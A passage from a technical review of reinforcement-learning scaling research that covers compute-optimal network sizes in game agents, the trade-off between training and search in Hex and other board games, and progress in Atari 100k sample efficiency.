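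At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the law overestimated the best network size by 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax. The error in StarPilot hardly mattered, since networks of the predicted size were rated only 8 Elo points below the best. As in the earlier study, games with similar exponents could need networks of very different sizes. The best network for StarPilot at this budget was 14 times larger than the best for Craftax, perhaps because the StarPilot agent also had to learn to interpret images.

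Zheng and colleagues also wanted to predict performance, which can't be done with intrinsic performance. They used Elo ratings, although the games are single-player. To compare two agents, they ran both on the same 1,024 reserved levels. The agent with the higher score on a level got a win, and a tie gave each agent half a win. They set the rating for random play at zero. Counting wins avoids the jumps in the score, because a win counts the same whether the margin is 1 point or 10. When they tried the average score instead, the law for it fitted the StarPilot data but predicted larger runs poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs.

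| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Elo gain for ten times the compute | 241 | 224 |
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Best Elo found at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Elo achieved at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |

A gain of 241 points means an agent with ten times the compute should win on 80% of levels, and a gain of 224 points means 78%. These ratings don't measure how large the wins are. An agent that scored just one point more on every level would win every comparison.

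At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. Under the fitted law, scoring 80 points lower is equivalent to training with less than half the compute. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added 98 points instead of the predicted 224, partly because the result at 10¹⁸ had been better than predicted. Zheng and colleagues trained only one size of network at 10¹⁹, so the shortfall could come from a poor choice of size or settings, or from gains that shrink as compute grows. This matters for forecasting because forecasts usually extrapolate the law much further than a factor of 100.

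The Craftax run at 10¹⁹ FLOP still set a record, scoring 54.0% compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published agent. But it trained on 135 billion frames (one per environment step), while the earlier agent trained on 4 billion. A person taking one action per second would need more than 4,000 years to take 135 billion steps. Zheng and colleagues were aiming for compute efficiency and say they used this much data on purpose. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the compute well, because the new agent also trained on 34 times as many frames.

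### Where the smaller network wins

In Craftax, the best model size didn't always grow with the compute budget. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks and found that the larger one did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. They excluded the 10¹⁴ results when they fitted the training settings for Craftax.

They think the design of the game is responsible. On most levels of Craftax, the player has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next level. On the first level the way to the dungeon is always open, but it is inside a mountain and hard to reach. The agent first learns to fight, because fighting is easier and earns rewards. Later it learns to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and it stops fighting because it no longer needs to.

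A network that replaces one skill with another doesn't need more capacity. While this happens, the smaller network has an advantage because it gets more experience from the same compute. The agents' records support this explanation. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOP, agents of both sizes improved mainly by fighting better and rarely entered the dungeon. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they had begun to enter it and avoid battles. But this explanation is a conjecture from one game, and no experiment tested whether changing the rules would remove the effect.

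Zheng and colleagues connect it to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (*Ray Interference*, 2019) identified in a much simpler setting. In that setting, an agent faces one of two situations and must choose between two actions, where the right action depends on the situation. The network uses one parameter in both situations, so learning the right action for one pushes it towards the wrong action for the other.

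The agent also learns from the results of its own actions, so it learns slowly when it rarely picks the right one. If it picks the right action with probability *p*, its learning signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 when *p* = 0.01. A program trained on the correct answers gets a signal proportional to 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 at the same *p*, or a hundred times stronger.

When an agent uses one network for several situations and its behavior determines what experience it gathers, learning can make a weak skill worse. Suppose the agent is right 30% of the time in one situation and 10% in another. Under the equations in *Ray Interference*, the next updates improve the stronger skill and worsen the weaker one. The agent returns to the weaker skill only after it has nearly mastered the stronger one, and by then it has almost no signal to learn from. Its overall performance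 barely changes for a long time before rising again. With eight situations, each plateau lasts exponentially longer than the one before. The problem disappears if each situation has its own network, or if the agent gathers its experience by acting at random.

This explains why an agent might learn skills one at a time, but it doesn't by itself explain why a smaller network would outperform a larger one. For that, Zheng and colleagues rely on their argument about swapping skills. If they are right, similar reversals could occur at larger budgets whenever a game rewards an agent for dropping one skill for another. They conclude that there may be no single scaling law for all games, and that other algorithms may scale differently even in Craftax.

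### Reusing experience instead of enlarging the network

The laws so far leave out a third way to spend compute, training more on each stored step. EfficientZero relies heavily on this. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) showed that for one family of agents, more training per step reduces the experience needed in a predictable way, but didn't find the best balance between extra training and a larger network.

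Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, took up that problem using simulated robot tasks. Their agents learn the value of each action partly from their own estimates of what follows, like the agent in the corridor. The number of steps *D* that an agent needs to reach a given level of performance roughly follows

$$D \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

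where σ is the number of training updates per environment step, *N* is model size, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. Total compute is proportional to σ × *N* × *D*.

Doubling σ or *N* doubles the compute per step, so it reduces total compute only if the agent then needs less than half as many steps. The agent always needs at least *D*_min steps, so once it needs fewer than twice that many, another doubling can't halve the number, and any further reduction in experience increases total compute.

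Fu and colleagues then compared ways of using the same compute. Increasing only the number of updates per step required 26% more data on average than the best mix of updates and network size, and enlarging only the network required 11% more. They recommend enlarging the network and mildly increasing updates, though many combinations did almost equally well and the best mix varied between tasks. Extra updates also lengthen training more than a larger network does, because updates have to run one after another, while a larger network can do much of its extra arithmetic in parallel.

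Small networks also have a problem that Fu and colleagues call TD-overfitting (TD stands for temporal difference, a method in which a network learns from its own later estimates). With a larger batch size, a small network fitted its training data better but did worse on data it hadn't trained on. A large network could use larger batches without this problem.

To find the cause, a second network was trained to copy the main network's value targets without affecting the agent. Even a large copy predicted poorly on new data when the main network was small, while even small copies did fairly well when the main network was large. The problem therefore lay mostly in the targets. A small network that learns from its own estimates is training on poor targets, and fitting them more closely doesn't help.

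These results come from simulated robots, with networks and tasks very different from those in Atari, so they don't show that EfficientZero would do better with a larger network. EfficientZero's search may already correct some of a small network's poor estimates.

### Agents that learn a model

DreamerV3 is a planning agent, although it uses its learned model only for practice and doesn't search before it moves. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained six sizes of it, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). They used Crafter, the simpler survival game from which Craftax developed, and a task in a three-dimensional world. Larger networks scored higher and needed fewer environment steps. Training more on each stored step also reduced the number of environment steps needed.

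So in these tasks a developer can use more compute to improve sample efficiency in two ways. But Hafner and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law or look for the best way to divide a compute budget. The largest network has 33 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it could need much less experience and still use more compute to reach the same score.

Larger versions of DreamerV3 don't always perform better, either. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025), a larger version did better at making a simulated two-legged walker run but worse at making a four-legged robot walk.

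In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained models of Atari games, in different sizes, on 100,000 recorded steps from each of the 26 games in Atari 100k. When each game had its own model, larger models were more accurate in some games and less accurate in others. When one model learned all 26 games, making it larger helped in every game, once it was big enough to fit its training data. This fits the suspicion that EfficientZero can use a tiny network because it learns one game at a time from little data.

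Policies trained entirely inside Kim's models reached a median of 77% of the way from random play to expert play. But the recordings came from an expert agent that had practised for hundreds of millions of steps, so the 100,000 steps leave out most of the experience behind the result. Kim also kept the amount of data fixed, so the study can't show how to divide compute between a larger model and more play.

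Zheng and colleagues explicitly leave planning agents to future work, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a compute-optimal split between model size and experience for an agent that learns its model from its own play and plans with it. Two other studies from 2026 cover parts of the problem:

- *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales a learned model for robots from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and finds that success at planned tasks rises predictably with training compute. The model learns from recorded robot data, so the study doesn't cover an agent that has to gather its own experience.
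- Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive how to divide a data budget between examples of what happens next and examples of what earns a reward. Their theory doesn't include model size, and in their tests the bound behind it typically overestimated the real error by a factor of about 65.

Jones fit scaling laws for AlphaZero in Hex, but that agent searches with the game's exact rules rather than a learned model. For A2C, training compute is model size times the number of steps. EfficientZero, which learns its model, also runs its network on every imagined step, so a larger network increases the compute needed for each one. The developer could offset this by having the agent play less, search less or reuse old play less, and the best choice may differ from game to game.

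Measuring this would take a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues needed 196 combinations of learning rate, batch size and model size for each budget, with repeated runs of each. Also trying four amounts of search and four amounts of reuse would raise the number of combinations per budget to 3,136.

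## Trading training against search during play

The scaling laws in the previous section describe training, but a planning agent can also play better after training by searching longer before each move. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used most of its compute this way, evaluating over 100 million positions per second. AlphaZero relies on both training and search, so a developer who wants a stronger AlphaZero has to decide whether to use more compute for training or for search. Jones measured how much of one substitutes for the other in Hex.

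### The Hex experiment

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved copies of each agent during training, 2,800 in all, to measure its strength after different amounts of compute. Training took about 500 GPU-hours on consumer cards. Each copy then played 1,024 games against every other copy for the same board, half of them as Black, who moves first.

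Hex can't end in a draw, and with perfect play the first player always wins, so two perfect players who take turns going first win half the games each. The best agents won about half of 128 games against MoHex, the perfect player whose rating is set to zero.

For each board and each amount of training compute, Jones took the rating of the strongest agent, whatever the size of its network. With very little compute, even the strongest agent plays at random. After that, the best rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until it reaches perfect play. The rising part follows

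$$\text{Elo} = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

where *C* is training compute in FLOP and *n* is the number of rows on the board.

Multiplying compute by ten adds about 500 Elo, and doubling it adds about 150. Under the Elo formula, a player 150 points ahead wins 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds.

He points out that a player with twice its opponent's compute would win exactly two thirds of the time in a simple lottery, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If A draws two numbers and B draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, and two of them are A's. In general, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' compute, so each tenfold increase is worth 400 Elo. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove this for any continuous distribution of scores and use it as a yardstick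 for language-model agents, whose long reasoning is itself a kind of search.

Playing Hex might then amount to picking from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to compute. Jones only suggests this and says the resemblance may be a coincidence. The measured slope is also somewhat steeper than the lottery's. A player with ten times the opponent's compute should win 95% of games in Hex, compared with 91% in the lottery.

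### What a larger board costs

Each extra row lowers the rating by 430 Elo at a given amount of compute. Ten times the compute adds 510 Elo, so making up the loss takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute.

Perfect play on a 9 by 9 board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP according to the formula, and the fastest agent reached it in just under three hours on one graphics card. An 11 by 11 board has two more rows, so perfect play should take 7 × 7 = 49 times as much compute. That is 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about six days on the same card. With the same compute budget as before, the agent for the larger board ends up 860 points short of perfect play and should win less than 1% of its games against a perfect opponent.

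The figure of 49 is an extrapolation, because Jones trained no agents on boards larger than 9 by 9, and MoHex doesn't play perfectly on them. There is some reason to trust it, since formulas fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as he added more boards to the fit. But the number depends on how he rated the agents. As a check, he also rated every agent by its games against a single top player. The results were noisier, and in that fit ten times the compute adds 600 Elo, while each extra row on the board subtracts 590. Each row then requires 9.6 times as much compute, and the 11 by 11 board requires 93 times as much as the 9 by 9, rather than 49.

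Two of his other figures don't follow from his fitted parameters. He says each added row widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo and quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play at all. The parameters imply that the gap widens by 270 Elo and the compute about doubles. The 270 figure also agrees better with the gap of about 2,000 Elo he reports on the 9 by 9 board.

Jones wondered whether skill would jump at some point, which might mean that the agents had discovered a key idea. He found no jumps as compute or board size increased, but he thinks this could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

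### Swapping search for training

All of these ratings come from agents that searched 64 positions per move, both in training and in the rated games. When Jones varied the search on the 9 by 9 board, he found that an agent with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about 15 times less search compute.

Suppose an agent trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP reaches a certain rating by searching 300 positions per move. A network of the same size trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP needs to search only 20 positions per move to play equally well, and one trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP needs between one and two.

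Extra training can replace search only until the agent searches a single position per move, when it plays the move its network ranks highest. Further training can make the agent stronger, but it can't reduce the compute used per move unless the developer also shrinks the network. Search has a limit too, because each trained network's rating levels off as its search tree grows.

Whether extra training or extra search uses less compute overall depends on how much the agent will play. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 FLOP per position was enough to play perfectly on the 9 by 9 board. With that network, cutting the search from 300 positions to 20 saves 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOP per move, and the extra training needed to compensate takes 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The savings match the extra training compute after 64 million moves, or at least 1.5 million games. For a single match, searching more takes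 far less compute.

Jones had expected search to take less compute than training and was surprised that one could be traded for the other so simply. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the agent's play in every position it might meet.

Training and search probably trade off at a constant rate only over a limited range. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network for two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested it against the conventional engine Stockfish with different amounts of search.

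| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search adds almost 1,600 points to this network, and even the longest search takes less than five seconds. But each tenfold increase in search adds fewer points than the last. This may be partly because Braun saved time in the two longest searches by exploring 4 and 16 branches at once, so each branch started without the results of the others.

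### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar study on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after placing each one. A Connect Four position has at most 7 possible moves, compared with up to 288 in Pentago.

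They report playing strength instead of Elo. A player with twice the strength of another has two-to-one odds of winning against the other, so each exponent below is the Elo gain per tenfold increase, divided by 400.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength against training compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
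| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

If strength grows as *N*^0.88 with network size and as *C*^0.55 with compute, then the best network size grows as *C*^(0.55/0.88), or about *C*^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is 4.2 times as large. The 0.62 exponent is close to those Hilton and colleagues found for agents without search.

The two games have almost the same exponents, although their rules differ a good deal. An exponent of 0.55 means that ten times the compute adds 220 Elo, and that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins only 59% of games. Neumann and Gros calculate that the Hex results correspond to a much higher exponent, about 1.3. They don't know why Hex differs, but point out that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks, while they varied only width. They also left most training settings at their defaults, and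 tuning might change the exponents. The two-thirds rule doesn't carry over to these two games, so the lottery's match with the Hex results looks more like a coincidence.

If the law also held for Go and chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have played better with networks up to 100 times larger, trained with the same compute. Neumann and Gros are cautious about extending the law to these programs, because Go and chess are much bigger games and the networks are of another type. DeepMind also had a good reason to prefer smaller networks, because they let a program search more positions in the same time.

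One study tested the trade-off between network size and search in Connect Four by giving fully trained agents the same amount of compute per move, so the smallest networks could search up to about 100 times more positions than the largest. Larger networks still did better, but only up to a certain size, which increased with the compute available per move. A developer whose agent has to move quickly may therefore want a smaller network than the one that is optimal under the training law.

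### How often positions recur

These power laws may arise because some positions occur much more often than others. Suppose both players choose at random among seven moves. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the 7 positions after it in one game out of 7, and each of the 49 after those in one out of 49. If we rank positions from most to least frequent, a position's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found it in their trained agents' games, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.0.

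Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn common tasks before rare ones and need a fixed amount of capacity for each. A larger network can therefore learn rarer tasks, but each additional task matters less because it comes up less often, and this produces a power law. Neumann and Gros found something similar in Connect Four. Their agents judged the most frequent positions most accurately, and larger networks made smaller errors. This is surprising because the most frequent positions come early in the game and are the hardest to work out by calculation, and it suggests that frequency matters more than difficulty.

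They also varied how randomly the agents chose their moves in the rated games, which changed how often positions recurred. The exponent for network size changed too, even at settings where the quality of individual moves stayed the same. But the theory fits only loosely, because it predicts a sharp boundary between positions a network has learned and those it hasn't, whereas the errors rose gradually.

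In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, larger networks played better only up to a certain size, after which they played worse. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play doesn't explain the limit.

Neumann and Gros attribute this to how these games end. Players keep removing pieces, so a huge variety of mid-game positions leads to the same few endings. Two kings alone on a checkers board can be arranged in only 992 ways. These endings therefore recur often, and in Oware they make up over 80% of positions beyond roughly the 160 most frequent. Larger networks judged these endings better but openings worse. The loss in openings matters more, because search can easily solve endings without the network but relies heavily on the network's judgement in openings.

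During training, the largest Oware network first got better at openings and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that it forgets openings but not endings because the value of an opening keeps changing as the agent improves, while the value of an ending hardly changes. This is still a hypothesis. Removing late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers.

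### Search outside board games

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero, trained on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, kept improving when it could search for up to 10 seconds per move. It matched AlphaZero, which had the real rules, even though errors in MuZero's learned model could have built up as it searched further ahead.

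Search during play helped much less in Atari than in Go. The average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, when it just follows its network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the network has already learned most of what search could add.

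In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) investigated where MuZero's search is useful. They removed it from different stages and retrained the agent on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board and the control of three simulated bodies. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

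| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to make training targets) | 46.7% |
| Making training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training. After training, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Training didn't usually need deep search, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go.

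Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained agents up to 625 simulations per move. At that level, the median score fell 4.7 points below normal, so the extra search hurt performance. Errors in the learned model don't seem to fully explain the drop, since replacing the model with the real game raised the median by only about 2 points.

Errors in the agent's value estimates are another cause. A trained agent rarely makes bad moves, so it has little experience of what follows them and may badly overrate the results. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to a search that tries all moves equally, scores collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of a learned model. MuZero's usual search avoids most of this problem by staying close to moves the network already gives high probability, but that also limits what it can discover.

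The researchers then tested whether search could make up for missing training, as it does in Hex. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching by simulating moves in the real game helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below what an agent trained on the new mazes would get.

So the exchange rate between training and search in Hex doesn't apply to these games. The implications for harder problems are less clear because, as Hamrick and colleagues acknowledge, many popular test tasks may not require much planning.

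### Does search scale to complicated worlds?

A common objection to planning agents is that tree search takes too much computation when the world is complicated. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so an agent that acts 15 times a second and looks one minute ahead faces 18⁹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, a number with more than 1,100 digits. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) points out that searching without guidance is intractable even in chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that planning pixel by pixel is intractable in any large problem.

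The number of possible action sequences overstates the difficulty of search, because no modern agent tries them all. In Atari, MuZero runs only 50 simulations per move, guided by its network, and gets useful training targets from them. The stronger objection is that search can't look far enough ahead. Each simulation extends the tree by at most one step, so 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead, or about three seconds at 15 actions per second. A search that short can correct a clumsy movement, but if the result of a decision only shows up an hour later, the choice depends almost entirely on the network's estimate of the value at the end of those three seconds.

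One reply is that agents could search over abstract plans. A person planning a trip chooses between the train and the plane, then between hotels, and doesn't consider individual footsteps. With ten options at each of three stages, there are only 1,000 plans to compare. Hamrick and colleagues give this idea some support by suggesting that learning good abstractions may matter at least as much as learning a better model. MuZero is weak evidence for it, because its model leaves out irrelevant details of the screen but still moves forward one action at a time. An agent that plans in larger units has to learn which units are useful and predict whether it can carry out each stage.

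The other reply is that a network can learn to do what search does, so a trained agent doesn't need an explicit tree. MuZero's good play with one simulation is an example. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, and that it reached grandmaster strength without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents future moves. In positions with a single best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from inside the network with 92% accuracy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, argues that learned preferences override this look-ahead.

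Training has also not fully replaced search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) found that looking just one move ahead with a value network beats choosing moves directly from a policy network. If training could replace search in chess at the rate measured in Hex, which nobody has shown, doing without the 100,000 searches per move in Braun's longest test would take about 18,000 times more training, or over 120 years on the same eight GPUs.

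The network also needs a source for the skill it absorbs. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from an engine that searches, and MuZero's network learned from its own tree search. If tree search is too weak to produce good training targets in a complicated world, the agent has to learn mainly from the results of its actions, which usually takes far more experience.

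## How fast agents have come to need less play

There are two ways to measure how fast agents have come to need less play. One is to fix the amount of play and compare scores, as Atari 100k does at 100,000 steps. This shows which agent is better, but not how much practice the better agent saves, because doubling a score may be easy in one game and very hard in another. The other is to fix a score and find the fewest environment steps any agent had needed to reach it by each date. If the best agent needs 40 million steps and the best agent two years later needs 10 million, sample efficiency has doubled twice, so its doubling time is 12 months.

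### Doubling times

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used the second method for Atari and for tasks in which an agent moves a simulated body. Dorner read the numbers off learning curves in published papers rather than training agents. For each new paper, Dorner recorded the lowest number of steps any agent had needed up to then, and fitted an exponential curve to these records. Papers that didn't beat the record still added a data point, so long periods without progress lengthened the doubling time.

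For Atari, the fixed scores were the median human-normalized scores of four successive agents on 57 games.

| Task and score | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Atari, level of DQN | 11 months |
| Atari, level of Double DQN | 10 months |
| Atari, level of Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| Atari, level of C51 | 18 months |
| Simulated bodies, agent given exact positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months, 11 on average |
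| Simulated bodies, agent given images | 4 to 9 months, 5 on average |

The Atari figures are close to an earlier result from image recognition, where the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network halved every 16 months.

Some of these estimates depend heavily on which dates are included. At C51's level, the record changed only once in three years. Fitting only the dates when it changed gives a doubling time of 1.2 months, while including the flat period up to August 2020 gives 43 months. At DQN's level, the estimate stays between 8 and 12 months under the same choices. The trend for agents given images covers less than three years, and it can't continue for long. One of these agents' tasks is to make a two-legged body walk, and Dorner calculates that if the trend continued, an agent would learn to do this from a single step of experience within six and a half years.

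The most ambitious projects used far more play even as agents came to need less. Between 2015 and 2020, the most play anyone used per Atari game rose from 200 million frames to 90 billion, or from 39 days to almost 48 years at the console's normal speed. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with unlimited play, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million frames. Dorner concludes that roughly half the progress in scores came from more play, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

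### From SimPLe to the agents of 2026

Atari 100k was introduced in 2019 along with SimPLe, an agent that learned to predict a game's screens and practised on the predictions. Later that year, other researchers took Rainbow, an existing agent that does not predict screens, and changed its settings to suit a small amount of play. Data-Efficient Rainbow, as this version was called, had a higher median score than SimPLe, although it contained no new algorithm. In 2020, SPR trained its network to predict its own future hidden states. In 2021, EfficientZero combined a very similar training signal with tree search.

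*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) showed that an agent could do about as well without planning. Its agent, BBF, estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. The image-processing part of BBF's network has 15 layers, compared with 3 in DQN's, and each layer is four times the standard width. BBF also makes 8 training updates per environment step, compared with DQN's one update every four steps.

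Neither change works well by itself. The performance of SR-SPR, BBF's predecessor, collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its network. A network that trains many times on a small amount of play tends to overfit its earliest experience. BBF therefore partly resets its network every 40,000 updates. It replaces the weights in the last layers with random numbers, moves those in the earlier layers halfway towards random numbers, and then retrains the network on the stored play.

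BBF also changes its value targets over the first 10,000 updates after each reset. The targets start with ten real rewards, which lets the network learn quickly but leaves errors in its final estimates, and the number gradually falls to three. Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which raises the weight of a reward 100 steps away from 5% of its full value to 74%. The agent therefore learns short-term consequences before long-term ones. Murphy ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the extra updates and the resets.

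*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returned to search. For old play, it replaces real rewards with the average value found by a fresh search in the learned model, whereas the original EfficientZero only reduces the number of real rewards it uses. V2 keeps the real rewards for recent play and early in training, when the model is still poor. On Atari, it also uses fewer simulations per search than the original.

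The table gives human-normalized scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of scores from all runs across the 26 games. A range means publications give different figures, and an asterisk marks scores that aren't comparable with the rest.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM | Compute per game, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% | | |
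| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 2019 | 35% | 19% | 18% | |
| SPR | 2020 | 62–70% | 40–42% | 34% | |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 190–195% | 109–116% | 102% | 28–34 GPU-hours |
| IRIS | 2022 | 105% | 29% | 50% | 84–168 GPU-hours |
| SR-SPR | 2023 | 127% | 69% | 63% | 6 GPU-hours |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% | 105% | 5 GPU-hours |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | | |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | | | 98 GPU-hours |
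| JEDI | 2026 | 145%* | | | 38 GPU-hours |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | | | 96%* | 8.1 times BBF at the same settings |

JEDI is similar to DIAMOND but needs less compute and predicts compressed states instead of screens. In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained it with two batch sizes and reported the better result for each game, which gives it an advantage over agents that used one setting for all 26 games. MeanQ-BBF, an ensemble of five BBF networks, made only 2 updates per step. The fair comparison for its score is the 84% that BBF reached in the same study, not BBF's published 105%.

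Even the other scores are only roughly comparable. The BBF figures average 50 training runs per game, while the EfficientZero figures average only three, so the 3-point gap between their IQMs means little. The GPU-hours are also only roughly comparable, because they come from different types of GPU and EfficientZero also used about 512 processor cores.

It isn't clear which agent of 2025 or 2026 is best. EfficientZero V2 has the highest mean and median in the table, but the table is incomplete, and recent papers often compare agents only within one family. Lim and colleagues, for example, leave out search-based agents. *From Observations to Events* (2026) adds a way of recognising events to two existing agents, DreamerV3 and Simulus, and plots the new versions' learning curves against those of the originals.

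### Easier games and better tuning

The 26 games in Atari 100k are a favourable sample of the 57 that researchers normally use. Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF on 29 of the other games and found them significantly harder. DQN's scores fell even more than BBF's on these games, so the drop doesn't suggest that Schwarzer and colleagues had tuned BBF to the benchmark.

Some of the missing games are hard because the agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to fetch a key before earning any points. Random actions almost never earn a point in this game or in Freeway. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games of Atari 100k as not requiring advanced exploration or memory.

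Agents still fail at some of the 26 games. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in Freeway, where EfficientZero had scored 21.8, and reached 0.1% of the human level in Private Eye. It beat the human level in 15 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero and 12 for BBF. Progress on the hardest games doesn't change the median, and the interquartile mean (IQM) largely excludes these games because it drops the lowest quarter of runs, which includes those that make no progress.

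Early agents also look worse than they were, because nobody had tuned them for so little play. Dorner notes that tuning Rainbow for small amounts of data improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold. When researchers began to focus on low-data play around 2019, part of the rapid progress came from changing settings they could have changed earlier. Tuning can't keep producing such gains indefinitely, and good settings for one task often don't transfer to another. The step counts also leave out the play researchers use to find good settings.

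Researchers have also changed their preferred statistic over the years, and the ranking of agents can depend on it. EfficientZero beats BBF on the median but loses on the mean and the IQM. DIAMOND has a slightly higher mean than JEDI, but Lim and colleagues also report a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to an agent's worst games, and JEDI leads on that by 0.377 to 0.319. If scores above 100% count as 100%, BBF averages 66% and EfficientZero 63%, so both are far from human-level play in every game.

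These weaknesses affect the estimated speed of improvement more than the conclusion that agents improved. On 55 games, with a rule that randomly repeats some of the agent's actions, BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN after 500 times as much. BBF appeared 99 months after DQN, which implies that sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, the same as Dorner's estimate at DQN's level. The agreement is partly luck, because Schwarzer and colleagues also say that BBF matched DQN at 256 hours, which is only about 140 times as much play and implies a doubling every 14 months.

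### Buying sample efficiency with compute

Many of the agents in the table need less play partly because they train more on each step. Rainbow makes one update every four steps, Data-Efficient Rainbow makes one per step, SPR makes two, and BBF makes eight. EfficientZero makes 1.2 per step, but its batches are eight times larger than BBF's, so it reuses its stored play about as often as BBF does.

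But compute doesn't explain all of the progress. BBF makes 32 times as many updates per step as DQN but takes far fewer steps, so it makes 800,000 updates in total, compared with DQN's 12.5 million. BBF's network is larger, so each update takes more compute, and the saving in FLOP is smaller than the saving in updates. BBF also reaches about the same IQM as EfficientZero in at most a quarter of the GPU time, and JEDI nearly matches DIAMOND's mean in 38 GPU-hours instead of 98. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports results competitive with those of model-based agents in substantially less training time. Its agent learns to predict the next observation but doesn't use the predictions for planning or imagined practice.

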